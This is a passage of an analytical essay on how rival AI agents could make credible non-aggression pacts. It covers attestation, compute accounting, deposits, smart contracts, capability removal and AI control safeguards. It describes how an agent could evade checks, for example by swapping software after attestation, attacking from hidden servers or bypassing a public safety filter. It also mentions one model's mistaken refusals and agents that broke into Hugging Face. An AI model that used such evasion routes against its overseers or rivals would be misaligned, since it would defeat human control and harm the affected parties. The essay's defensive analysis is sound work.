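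Plain language largely prevents harmless differences in wording from causing failed matches, but it introduces misreadings. When Glass had two other models decide the same 81 cases, they agreed with the first model on 79 and 78. The disagreements were over how to apply vague terms, such as whether a strategy's conditions counted as a norm of reciprocity. One of the models, Claude Fable 5, also refused to decide eight cases because its safety filter mistook a harmless strategy for a cybersecurity risk, so another model had to decide them. A refusal during a confrontation could be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

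The result also depended on the model that interpreted the strategies. If two agents each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent with their rules. The model's output was sharing. Glass attributes this to the model rather than the strategies, so a different interpreter could lead to war under the same pact. In the experiment, one neutral model interpreted the strategies for all the agents. Two rivals would have to either trust the same interpreter or each use their own, and then they might disagree about what the pact requires.

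A developer could combine the two approaches by letting a language model do most of an agent's work while a short, readable program decides whether the agent may attack. The rival would have to understand only the short program. This would work only if the agent had no other way to attack, such as through a subagent, and the rival could be sure that the program it read was the one in control.

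## Proving to a rival which program is running

A pact between programs offers no protection if an agent shows its rival one program and runs another. Suppose A shows B the copies-only program but runs one that always strikes. B's program finds an exact match and holds back, so A gets 12 and B gets −10. B can foresee this, so unless it can check what A is running, the source code A shows gives it no more assurance than the message "I will not attack you."

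### How attestation works

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software it is running. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, can't read or alter. Phones use these areas to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies use them to process customers' data without being able to see it.

Suppose A and B have agreed on a program whose code both can read. B can check in four steps that A is running it:

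1. A loads the program into the protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that would come out completely different if anyone changed a single character of the program.
2. B sends a random number that it has never used before, so that A can't answer with an old statement.
3. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the random number into a statement and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
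4. B checks the signature against a certificate that the hardware's maker has published. It also computes the fingerprint of the agreed program for itself and compares the two.

Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so B needs evidence about those too. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that a GPU can answer a similar challenge to show that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in protected mode.

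The copies-only pact needs little more than this, because each program can compare its rival's fingerprint with its own. A pact between two different programs is harder. They can't contain each other's fingerprints, because adding one to a program changes that program's own fingerprint. Instead, the agents would have to supply the expected fingerprints when the programs start, and the hardware would have to include them in the signed statement.

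The agreed program doesn't have to be the whole agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and post on messaging platforms. A public program runs a safety filter on what goes into and comes out of the developer's private agent, and the hardware fingerprints only the public program. When they tampered with a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed statement or the agent's answer, the check detected it every time. Producing a proof took about a tenth of a second, but the protected environment slowed the agent's responses by about a third and needed a computer that cost 18 times as much per hour.

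A could use this design for the short program that decides whether it may attack. But the proof shows only that the filter ran. One filter that Jin and colleagues tested recognised 54% of unsafe examples, and because its code is public, a malicious developer can look for ways around it. An agent that can run its own commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

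Another weakness is that the fingerprint describes only the software A loaded at the start, so A could stop the agreed program after B's check and start another. If B repeats the check every hour, A has up to an hour to attack with different software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI projects, suggests checks at random times, electricity meters, and a counter in the chip that advances whenever the chip runs without approved basic software. The counter would eventually expose a switch, but that would be little help if the attack had already disabled B.

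### What B has to take on trust

Attestation lets B trust A less, but only by trusting other people and things more.

| What B relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The chip's designer and manufacturer | They could keep copies of secret keys or build in a hidden way around the protection |
| The supply chain | Someone could alter or swap chips before delivery |
| The signing key | Anyone who extracts it can sign statements about programs that never ran |
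| The machine's surroundings | Someone with access to the machine could open it, or deduce its secrets from its power use |
| The agreed program | A flaw could let the agent get around the program without changing its fingerprint |

Physical access is the hardest of these problems for a pact between rivals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that trusted execution environments protect mainly against attacks by software. Commercial services therefore combine a chip maker's technology with a cloud company that guards the building. In a pact, however, the building may belong to A's principal, the party B suspects. The agents could run their programs in a data centre that neither principal controls, but they would then have to trust its operator.

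Secure hardware also has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's protective technologies in 2024 alone. An update can fix most flaws, but a flaw in the hardware itself usually remains until someone replaces the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips, about as many as NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

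Using cryptography, a program can produce a mathematical proof that it carried out a computation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without trusting the chip. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, reported that this worked for models about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. Such a proof would show that a particular model produced a particular output, but not that A was running nothing else.

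### How ready the hardware is

Companies already sell attestation for AI. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the approved versions of the model, supporting software and system prompt so that users can check them. Including the system prompt would let a rival check an agent's instructions as well as its model.

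The same technology is harder to use against a determined opponent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. Attestation that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the AI chips received the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D," which means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. In 2025, Baker and colleagues also judged the security features of the current and next generation of AI chips unlikely to be robust.

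One of Ansari's reasons was that the protected mode could not yet cover several GPUs working together. It now can, at least within one machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran it on eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. Well-configured software lost about 1–3% of its speed when running models and 10–13% when training them, while poorly configured software lost 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they did not test its security. They also did not connect several machines, which training the most advanced models requires.

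The slowdown from attestation is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject it. Two companies whose agents run in a neutral data centre could probably use attestation today to catch each other substituting software. It would be much weaker evidence between principals that could each spend millions on breaking into their own chips.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, rather than demand hardware that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspections rely on the same principle. This works if the inspecting side has time to react. Building a bomb takes a long time after someone breaks a seal, but an agent might need only minutes to launch a cyberattack.

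More ambitious designs would make the hardware enforce the rules as well as provide evidence. One proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would use a separate processor inside a sealed case to monitor all the data and instructions going to and from an AI chip. If the case were opened, the device would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. Chips could also require a licence that expires unless another party renews it, so that hidden or stolen chips would soon become useless.

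If B issued the licences, however, it could attack A by withholding one, which would shut A down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting B see every renewal without being able to block it. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to install them widely enough.

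### Known systems and hidden systems

Even perfect attestation would not fully reassure a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest argue that a worried rival has to believe two claims: that the powerful AI systems it knows about lack the ability or the inclination to attack it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. They base these claims on work by Baker and colleagues, who divide each into two. The table applies the resulting four claims to agents A and B.

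| What B needs to know | How A could cheat | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A's declared systems are the ones it runs | A declares a peaceful agent and runs another | Attestation, or re-running samples of A's work on separate computers |
| The declared systems would keep the pledge | The declared program has a loophole | Reading the code and testing the model |
| A's known chips do nothing else | The same servers also run an attacking agent | A complete signed log, or power measurements |
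| A has no hidden chips | A rents servers under another name | Tracking chips from the factory, and inspections |

Attestation helps with the claim about known systems because the question is whether a particular chip ran a particular program. But a valid signature from one chip is no evidence about any other chip, so attestation can't rule out hidden systems, such as a second copy of A with different orders.

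A more elaborate form of attestation could cover everything that a declared chip does. Each chip would keep a secure count of the statements it had signed, so that B would notice if A left one out. This would rule out secret work on declared chips, but A could still have undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues observe that a cheater will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Suppose attestation exposes a false program 99% of the time, but B would find hidden servers only 20% of the time. If A cheats, it will use hidden servers, so B's chance of catching it is about 20%, and making attestation more reliable would not change that.

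### Accounting for computing power

B could look for hidden systems by checking whether all of A's computing power is accounted for. A would declare which chips it owns and what each has been doing. B would then have to confirm that the list of chips is complete and that the declared work explains how much the chips were used.

A complete count is easier to check for AI chips than for most equipment, because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They could also locate a chip by timing its answers to signed challenges from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

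B could check the work A declares by using sensors to measure how much power A's chips use, and by repeating random parts of the work on computers B trusts. If the chips drew enough power for a much larger job than A declared, B would know that the declaration was incomplete.

These measurements are imprecise, and Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. If A has 10,000 chips and B can account for their use to within 2%, A could hide work equivalent to 200 chips. That would be too little to train a leading model quickly, but it could be enough to run many copies of an existing agent. Accounting for computing power could therefore reassure B that A is not secretly training a much stronger successor, but it would be weaker evidence that A has no hidden attacker. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments might also be dangerous,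 and that two of their methods, on-chip security features and devices that intercept data between chips, might be precise enough to cover some of these.

Human witnesses could supply some of the missing evidence. A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. But an agent may need no human help to launch a hidden subagent. Baker and colleagues propose training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although a developer determined to cheat could remove this training.

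A has to reveal more as it accounts for more of its computing power. A full declaration would include its model's weights, training data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Intercepting the data between chips would work only if the data were unencrypted or A shared the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest using a sealed group of computers to protect these secrets. B would provide and secure the machines, while A would control everything that left the room and might allow out only a "pass" or "fail". Both sides would have to inspect the equipment carefully, since B could hide a spying device in it.

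Even a bare list of where the chips are is sensitive, because B could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that shielding and deterrence could reduce the danger. But an agent that one surprise attack could disable would risk more by publishing the list, because it would have little left to retaliate with. Backups in undeclared places would protect it, but they are the kind of hidden system that the declaration is supposed to rule out.

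### Asking someone else to judge

Attestation can show B what program A runs, but if the program is a huge neural network, B may still not be able to tell what A will do. Leskelä considers whether a third party could judge whether a promise is sincere. Several agents might together build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them and no goals beyond judging commitments. Because they would all supervise its construction, no single agent could easily bias it. The arbitrator would only tell B whether A meant its promise, without punishing anyone. This is useful when A is honest but can't prove it.

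It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be than the agents. Researchers have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but still can't explain most of its behaviour. An arbitrator might therefore also have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how a developer trained the agent, how the agent has behaved in the past and small inconsistencies in its current behaviour. It would also have to become more capable as the agents improved. Leskelä doubts that the gains from more trustworthy promises would always justify the resources this would take, although agents might need the arbitrator only until they had settled their most important disputes.

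The arbitrator also can't solve type shift, since its judgement would no longer apply once A's developer retrained A. And the agents would have to trust a system more capable than any of them. If the arbitrator learned to attack, or if one party captured it, it would be a greater threat than the rivals it was supposed to reassure.

Leskelä suggests a chain of trust as a less demanding alternative. Suppose agents A and B can understand each other because they share many components, and B and C trust each other because of their history. A and C are too different to judge each other, but B can vouch for each of them to the other. Agents that are good at evaluating particular kinds of systems could also sell that service.

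Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each judgement is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both judgements in a chain of two are right only 81% of the time, and all the judgements in a chain of five only 59%. B may also have reasons to mislead the others, especially if it gains when A and C make an agreement. Leskelä expects trust to be uneven, with some pairs of agents able to verify each other far more easily than others, and thinks the path from this idea to a practical system is shaky. A chain of trust also can't enforce a promise. If A attacks C after B has vouched for A, B can only warn others or stop vouching for it.

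### Contracts on a public ledger

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single one can easily rewrite it. It can store smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically when their conditions are met. Sun and colleagues see this as a way for AI agents to make commitments without relying on a central authority that might cheat them.

A smart contract works best when everything it controls is on the ledger. If A and B are competing for digital money, they could put it into a contract that pays each of them half every month. Neither could later change the terms alone, even after growing much stronger, which addresses part of the power shift problem. Contracts can also hold deposits and destroy them if a party breaks its pledge. But a contract can't stop a stronger A from threatening B's servers until B hands over its monthly share.

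The ledger also depends on whoever records the transactions. On some blockchains, they can see other people's transactions before they take effect, simulate the results and insert their own first to profit from them. Sun and colleagues see this as a warning for cooperation between AI agents, since any mediator that sees both sides' plans has the same temptation and might also accept bribes. An agent could also flood the network with traffic so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

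Most contracts of this kind penalize violations after detecting them. This fails when a single betrayal is worth more than any penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. A successful first strike could be worth far more to an agent.

The greatest difficulty for a non-aggression pact is that a smart contract can act only on information that reaches the ledger. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with cars that coordinate at a junction by following a shared signal. An owner could gain by altering a car to misread the signal, even if the agreed rule ran perfectly. Similarly, a contract between A and B could contain a flawless rule for punishing an attack but never apply it, because the attack was not recorded on the ledger.

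Transfers of digital money are visible on the ledger, but corrupted data, stolen passwords and disabled servers are not, so someone would have to report those attacks. If B's report were enough to trigger the penalty, B could invent an attack to collect it. If A also had to agree, A would deny the attack. A neutral witness would need access to both sides' systems, and both sides could try to bribe it.

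The contract could instead require B to send a signal every hour and treat silence as a sign that A had attacked. This would work even if the attack disabled B completely. But B could then collect the penalty by going silent on purpose, and an ordinary power failure would look like an attack. Requiring A to submit a fresh attestation every hour would be more precise, since a program can check its digital signature. A missing or invalid attestation would trigger the penalty. A would then pay the penalty for changing its declared program even if nobody saw an attack, but it could avoid the penalty by attacking from a system it had never declared.

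## Deposits and removed capabilities as guarantees

B can use attestation to check which program A is running, but attestation gives A no reason to keep running it once A would benefit from attacking. A can create such a reason by arranging to lose something if it attacks, or it can give up its ability to attack. Patell and Guest examine both options in *Demonstrating Restraint*, but for states rather than AI agents. Their reasoning about losses applies to any player that weighs gains against losses, but some of the measures rely on voters and legislatures, which an AI agent doesn't have.

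### Four costly signals

A costly signal is an action whose cost makes a statement easier to believe. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a cost that they will incur only if they break their word, or they can sink costs by incurring them now, whatever happens later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the signaller incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct affects the cost, and combining the two distinctions gives four kinds.

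| Signal | When A pays | Does A's later conduct affect the cost? | Example between states | Possible equivalent for agent A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would embarrass a government if it broke it | A contract with damages for an attack |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Destroying something valuable |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining that base | A yearly fee to a neutral body |
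| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Building bomb shelters, which would reduce losses in a war | A deposit that A gets back if it keeps the peace |

Quek focused mainly on threats. A country that has already built shelters would lose less by fighting, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. Patell and Guest reverse the idea, so that the signaller recovers its costs by staying peaceful. In survey experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek found that all four signals improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. This result favours deposits, although AI agents may not judge signals as people do.

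Tying hands works only if someone will punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other states could do little to punish a country that had become more powerful than all of them. Two companies whose agents make such a promise are in a better position, because a court can still order the attacking agent's company to pay after the victim's agent has gone offline.

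A penalty also has to matter to whoever decides to attack. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that giving an AI agent legal obligations would not by itself make it care about breaking them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently wanted to understand a scorer, and a fine on OpenAI would probably have been irrelevant to that aim. A company's deposit gives the company a reason to restrain its agent, but it restrains the agent directly only if the agent wants to protect the company's money.

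### Why a hostile agent would pay too

Suppose A is about to become strong enough to disable B at will. B doesn't know whether A is peaceful or hostile, and B can still attack now, in which case A would lose 10. Disabling B later would gain A 50 if A is hostile and nothing if A is peaceful.

A peaceful A would burn up to 10 to avoid B's attack. A hostile A would burn up to 60, because it would avoid the loss of 10 and keep its chance of gaining 50. It would match any payment a peaceful A would make, so B would learn nothing from seeing A pay. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs can never separate the two types in their model, and extend the argument to installment costs. A hostile A that owes a yearly fee pays it until it is ready to strike. Since A bears the cost whether or not it attacks, the cost doesn't affect its choice once it is strong.

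If A would lose at least 50 by attacking, and nothing by staying peaceful, even a hostile A does better to keep the peace. Both types would accept this penalty to avoid B's attack, so B still can't tell them apart, but it no longer needs to. The penalty also works if A's type later changes, as long as A still cares about losing the money.

Patell and Guest find one case in which the penalty does reveal A's type. A hostile A may fear that B will overtake it if it doesn't use its advantage. If preventing this is worth at least 10 to A and the penalty is at least 60, A would rather fight now than accept the penalty, so its refusal shows that it is hostile.

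### How large a deposit must be

In the version of the strike game where a first strike is worth 12 and peace is worth 10, A gains 2 by attacking a peaceful B. Suppose each agent gives a deposit *D* to a neutral holder and gets it back if it stays peaceful. An attacker forfeits its deposit with probability *q*, which is below 1 because the holder may not find out who attacked. Attacking a peaceful B is then worth 12 − *qD* to A, so the deposit deters A if *qD* is more than 2. If *q* is 0.5, *D* has to be more than 4.

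A deposit slightly above 4 deters A only if A is almost certain that B will hold back. If A thinks B will strike with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10 − 20*p* and striking is worth 12 − 12*p* − *qD*. A holds back if *p* is at most (*qD* − 2)/8.

| Deposit, with *q* = 0.5 | Expected loss from attacking | Highest tolerable probability that B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/8 |
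| 12 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |

A deposit of 20 therefore keeps A peaceful whatever it expects B to do. But suppose a new model gives A so much power that attacking a peaceful B would now gain it 200. An attacker would still lose only 10 on average from the same deposit, so *D* would have to be more than 400 to deter A. A might also care less about losing its deposit if it became much richer.

Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. An agent could deposit a fixed share of its computing power, but it would have to keep adding to the deposit after it had become strong enough to refuse, so it might bind itself early. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar rule for threats. Before a defender knows how willing it will be to fight,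 it commits itself to a rule that sets how costly a signal it will send at each level of willingness. The paper discusses using laws or automated algorithms to carry out the rule. The agent could similarly let a program move more of its chips into the deposit as its total grew.

Large deposits also exclude weaker parties, since an agent with assets of 100 can't deposit 400, however peaceful it is. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) makes this point about digital currencies, where larger deposits make some attacks unprofitable but shut out participants with few assets.

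The repayment date matters too, because A can attack without losing its deposit once it has been repaid. Patell and Guest consider holding the deposit for a fixed period after A's AI reaches some level of ability, which would give B time to catch up or negotiate. Their other solution is a deposit that A can keep using. A would place many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and run them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if A attacked. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents deposit computing time and forfeit it if they break a contract, but it leaves the detailed design to future work.

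### Who holds the deposit

A deposit does not deter an agent that can take it back. Patell and Guest argue that if the holder destroys the deposit as soon as it notices an attack, A has to defeat B and the holder at the same time, which is harder than defeating B alone. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the holder can identify A as the attacker and a 50% chance that the holder survives. Then *q*, the chance of punishment, is 0.4, and a deposit above 5 offsets a gain of 2. If A grows so strong that the holder has only a 1% chance of surviving, *q* falls to 0.008, and offsetting a gain of 200 takes a deposit of more than 25,000. A power shift can therefore weaken a deposit both by raising the gain from an attack and by lowering the chance of punishment.

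The holder may also make mistakes or take bribes. If it confiscates A's deposit with probability *w* even when A keeps its promise, A loses *wD* on average by keeping it. The deposit then deters A only if (*q* − *w*)*D* is more than 2. With *q* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.1, *D* has to be more than 5. If *w* is equal to *q*, no deposit is large enough to deter A.

Designers of markets for AI agents face the same difficulty. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent locks up collateral for a job and can lose it after a violation such as an unauthorised transfer. Someone has to judge whether a violation took place. *SoK* (2026) warns that a compromised evaluator could approve fraudulent work or reject good work, and suggests that evaluators post their own deposits or decide in committees. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes leaving the judgment to a smart contract, on the grounds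 that nobody can sue an agent in court.

A smart contract doesn't help if the attacker controls the ledger that runs it. Some blockchains rely on participants called validators, who deposit coins and risk losing them if they sign conflicting versions of the ledger. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) shows how validators can coordinate such an attack without risking their deposits, however small their gain is relative to those deposits. Confiscating the deposits depends on the process the attackers have taken over, whereas courts can often enforce claims on ordinary collateral.

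Most of the gain from a first strike also lies outside any ledger. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) calls an attack on a blockchain expensive if it leaves the attacker worse off, not counting gains outside the blockchain. An attack that is expensive in this sense could still benefit the attacker overall if it permanently removed a rival.

Deposits are therefore most promising between agents whose principals answer to the same courts, because A would have to overpower a state to recover its money. They are much weaker between agents that work for rival states or agents that no state can control.

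### Giving up the ability to attack

A could instead make an attack impossible or extremely difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If B had good reason to believe the guarantee, it would not matter whether an attack would gain A 2 or 200. A's developer could remove its capability to attack, for example by ensuring that A can't break into computer networks. Or the developer could leave the capability in place and remove the disposition to use it, so that A would refuse to attack even if its principal ordered it to.

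Patell and Guest see four difficulties with such guarantees. Unlike much of their paper, these difficulties concern AI systems themselves, and they apply to agents almost unchanged.

Developers still cannot reliably steer how AI systems behave. Users often get systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and a principal that wanted to attack could keep trying. If A refused 99.9% of orders to attack and each attempt were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Removing the capability avoids this problem, but dangerous abilities may reappear as the system improves in general, so the developer would have to keep suppressing them.

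Verification is hard because B would have to confirm that something is absent, both in the systems it knows about and in any that A has hidden.

Dual-use inventions serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. A system that never attacks anyone could still help design a weapon that works without AI. A could also write a program that finds flaws in network software, and its principal could use the program against B. The guarantee would have to cover what A makes as well as what it does, which might stop A from doing useful research.

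Guarantees are hardest to extend to successors. Even if each model refused to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee, and each generation passed it on with 95% reliability, the guarantee would last ten generations only about 60% of the time. The developer might also build the successor without the current model's help.

A guarantee might last longer if it limited the agent's access instead of relying on its character. Ciliberto and colleagues designed a sealed environment, the Airlock, through which an agent must pass every action that affects what a contract protects. Both parties check the Airlock's software by attestation before they sign. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's conditions will hold whatever happens in response. A small program checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the Airlock doesn't carry out the action and returns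 the reason to the agent.

In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip, and the Airlock holds the family's passport and a €300 payment. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The contract requires a minimum rating that the hotel doesn't have on record, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. When a malicious email asks for the passport, the Airlock blocks that too. It doesn't need to detect the agency's self-interest or the trick in the email.

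Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious one, under certain assumptions about the environment and none about the agent itself. A's principal could therefore replace A's model without B having to examine the new one, as long as the successor stayed inside the same Airlock. This would remove much of the succession problem for the systems B knows about, but the Airlock would not restrict a copy running elsewhere.

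A contract against attacks would be harder to write than one for a trip. The parties have to describe accurately what each tool can do. Suppose the contract forbids A from changing anything on B's servers. A might still tamper with a software package that B later installs, and if the description of A's tools left this out, the Airlock could accept a valid proof and let the attack through. Ciliberto and colleagues have developed their design only for one agent under one contract, while a pact would need to bind both A and B.

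### Active shields and automatic degradation

An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits that prevent its use for a first strike. Drexler, who proposed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, wrote that until then "defense has required weapons that are also useful for offense." A shield that can fire only after an attack has begun would avoid this problem. An equivalent for AI agents would be a program that can disable another agent's servers only after it detects an attack from them.

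Patell and Guest set several requirements for shields. The rival has to be sure that the weapon is a shield, that nobody can remove its limits, and that its owner isn't building unrestricted replacements. Shields also have to make up a large enough part of the owner's arsenal, because a few of them won't reassure a rival that still faces many dangerous weapons. And neither side should be able to manipulate whether a shield unlocks. The owner could stage an attack on itself to unlock its shield, and the rival could disguise a real attack so that the shield stayed locked. Each side would also have reason to negotiate for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

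Limits on where a capability works may be easier to agree on. Patell and Guest imagine a missile that disables itself when it crosses into an adversary's airspace. It needs to determine only its location, not who started the war. Similarly, an agent's defensive tools could hold passwords that work only on its own servers. Nuclear powers already put locks on their weapons, but the locks stop individuals from firing them without permission and don't restrain the military as a whole.

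Under automatic degradation, credible evidence that A struck first triggers a mechanism that locks or destroys some of A's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its data centres. This is a deposit without a separate holder, so the same arithmetic applies. If A would lose assets worth 30 and the mechanism works 20% of the time, the expected loss is 6, which offsets a gain of 2 from striking first but not a gain of 200.

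B has to hide a real attack to defeat A's shield, but fake an attack to trigger A's degradation. Faking may be harder if the mechanism accepts only signed messages, since B could often hide an attack by jamming signals. With physical sensors, such as radar, hiding may be harder.

Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one of the parties formally reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar veto for AI agents would let people stop a penalty triggered by a false alarm, but a powerful attacker could also use it to escape punishment. Locking assets for a month instead of destroying them would make mistakes less harmful but weaken the deterrent. A could avoid the mechanism by training a successor outside it. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting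 such a project might itself trigger the penalty, though they consider this idea even more speculative than the rest.

### Disarming without becoming defenceless

An agent that gives up its weapons can no longer strike back. In the version of the strike game where a first strike is worth 12, A attacks an unarmed B, leaving it with −10. B can avoid this if it has some other way to make attacking worth less to A than peace.

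Defence is one way. Suppose A's attack succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attack leaves both agents with 0. Attacking an unarmed B is then worth 12*s* to A, while peace is worth 10. A does better with peace if *s* is below 5/6, so B's defences only have to stop more than one attack in six. But if a successful attack would gain A 200 more than peace, they have to stop more than 95% of attacks. Disarming is therefore much safer for B when A has little to gain, and if A grows, B's defences could become inadequate even though B hasn't changed.

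Deposits can make up for weak defences. If A also expects to lose 2 from its deposit whenever it attacks, attacking is worth 12*s* − 2, which is less than 10 unless the attack is certain to succeed. An unarmed B with poor defences could therefore be safe from an A that cares about its deposit, as long as the gain from an attack stays small.

The more an agent's defence relies on the same abilities as attack, the more it loses by disarming. Backups, spare servers and strict access controls protect B without threatening A. But if both agents use the same software, a flaw that B finds in order to repair its own servers is also a way into A's. Losing the ability to find flaws would weaken B's defence, so B would do better to keep that ability and give up the access needed to use it on A. Shutting down the machines that an attack comes from is even harder to separate from attacking, and those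 machines may belong to an innocent third party.

Defences can also alarm a rival. If A protects itself so well that B can't effectively strike back, A can attack more safely, unless it has already given up its means of attack.

If B disarms first, it depends entirely on its defences until A follows. The agents could avoid this by handing their attack tools and passwords to a neutral holder that locks them away only when it has received both sets. However, an agent that hands over its tools still knows how to make new ones, so B's defences would have to last at least as long as A would need to rebuild.

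## How control research could make a promise of peace believable

An agent that could rebuild its attack tools might still be harmless if safeguards stopped it from using them. Control research aims to develop such safeguards. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Redwood Research argues that developers should make sure their safeguards hold even if an AI system deliberately tries to defeat them. Developers would do this to protect themselves and the public, but a rival that knew the safeguards worked would also have less to fear.

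This suggests an argument in four steps, where A is the agent that makes the promise and B is its rival.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| B can't be sure of A's aims, and they may change | Leskelä, and Patell and Guest |
| Safeguards can stop A from doing serious harm whatever its aims | The goal of control research. Ciliberto and colleagues proved a version for one agent under one contract |
| A's principal can show B that A runs under such safeguards | Attestation can do part of this for systems that B knows about |
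| B can then believe a promise of peace without trusting A | An inference |

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists "oversight layers", which let a user or someone else intervene in an agent's actions, separately from devices that enforce commitments between agents. Under the argument here, oversight layers would enforce those commitments.

The closest proposal is in *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. The essay suggests that rival states could give an AI system control of weapons and let it enforce their agreements, because it might offer stronger guarantees of following fixed rules than any human institution. But every party would have to trust the enforcer, whereas control safeguards are meant to work on an agent that nobody trusts.

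### Why B can't rely on A's aims

People are somewhat good at judging each other's honesty, and Leskelä suggests that AI agents may be worse at it. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, while developers may train their agents by very different methods. Examining part of an agent may not help much, since the agent could use a trustworthy-looking part to deceive.

Good aims may not last either. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about governments that gain power, and B could reasonably have the same worry about A or A's principal.

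With safeguards, A may keep its ability and willingness to attack and still fail when it tries. This differs slightly from removing either one, and it doesn't require B to believe that A means well.

### The strike game with safeguards

In the version of the strike game where a first strike is worth 8, peace is worth 10 to each agent, a mutual strike is worth 0, and an agent that is struck while holding back gets −10. Suppose A's principal installs safeguards that stop some of A's attacks before they reach B, and that a stopped attack leaves B exactly as if A had held back.

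Let *p* be the probability that A tries to attack and *r* the probability that an attempt succeeds. B then faces a successful attack with probability *pr*. Its reasoning is otherwise the same as before, so it holds back as long as *pr* is at most 1/6.

| Probability that A tries to attack | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 83% |

Even if B is certain that A wants to attack, B does better to keep the peace when the safeguards stop at least five out of six attempts. A deposit can't achieve this, because it restrains only an agent that cares about losing it. The table also shows that some trust in A's aims can make up for weak safeguards.

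If a first strike is worth 12, both agents have to be restrained, as before. Suppose both run under safeguards, and an agent whose attack fails gets 0 because its principal shuts it down. But if both attack and only one succeeds, that one gets 12 and the other gets −10.

| Share of attacks that get through | Value of a first strike | Highest tolerable probability that the other agent tries to attack |
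|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | None (always strikes) |
| 80% | 9.6 | 6% |
| 60% | 7.2 | 53% |
| 50% | 6 | 89% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 100% |

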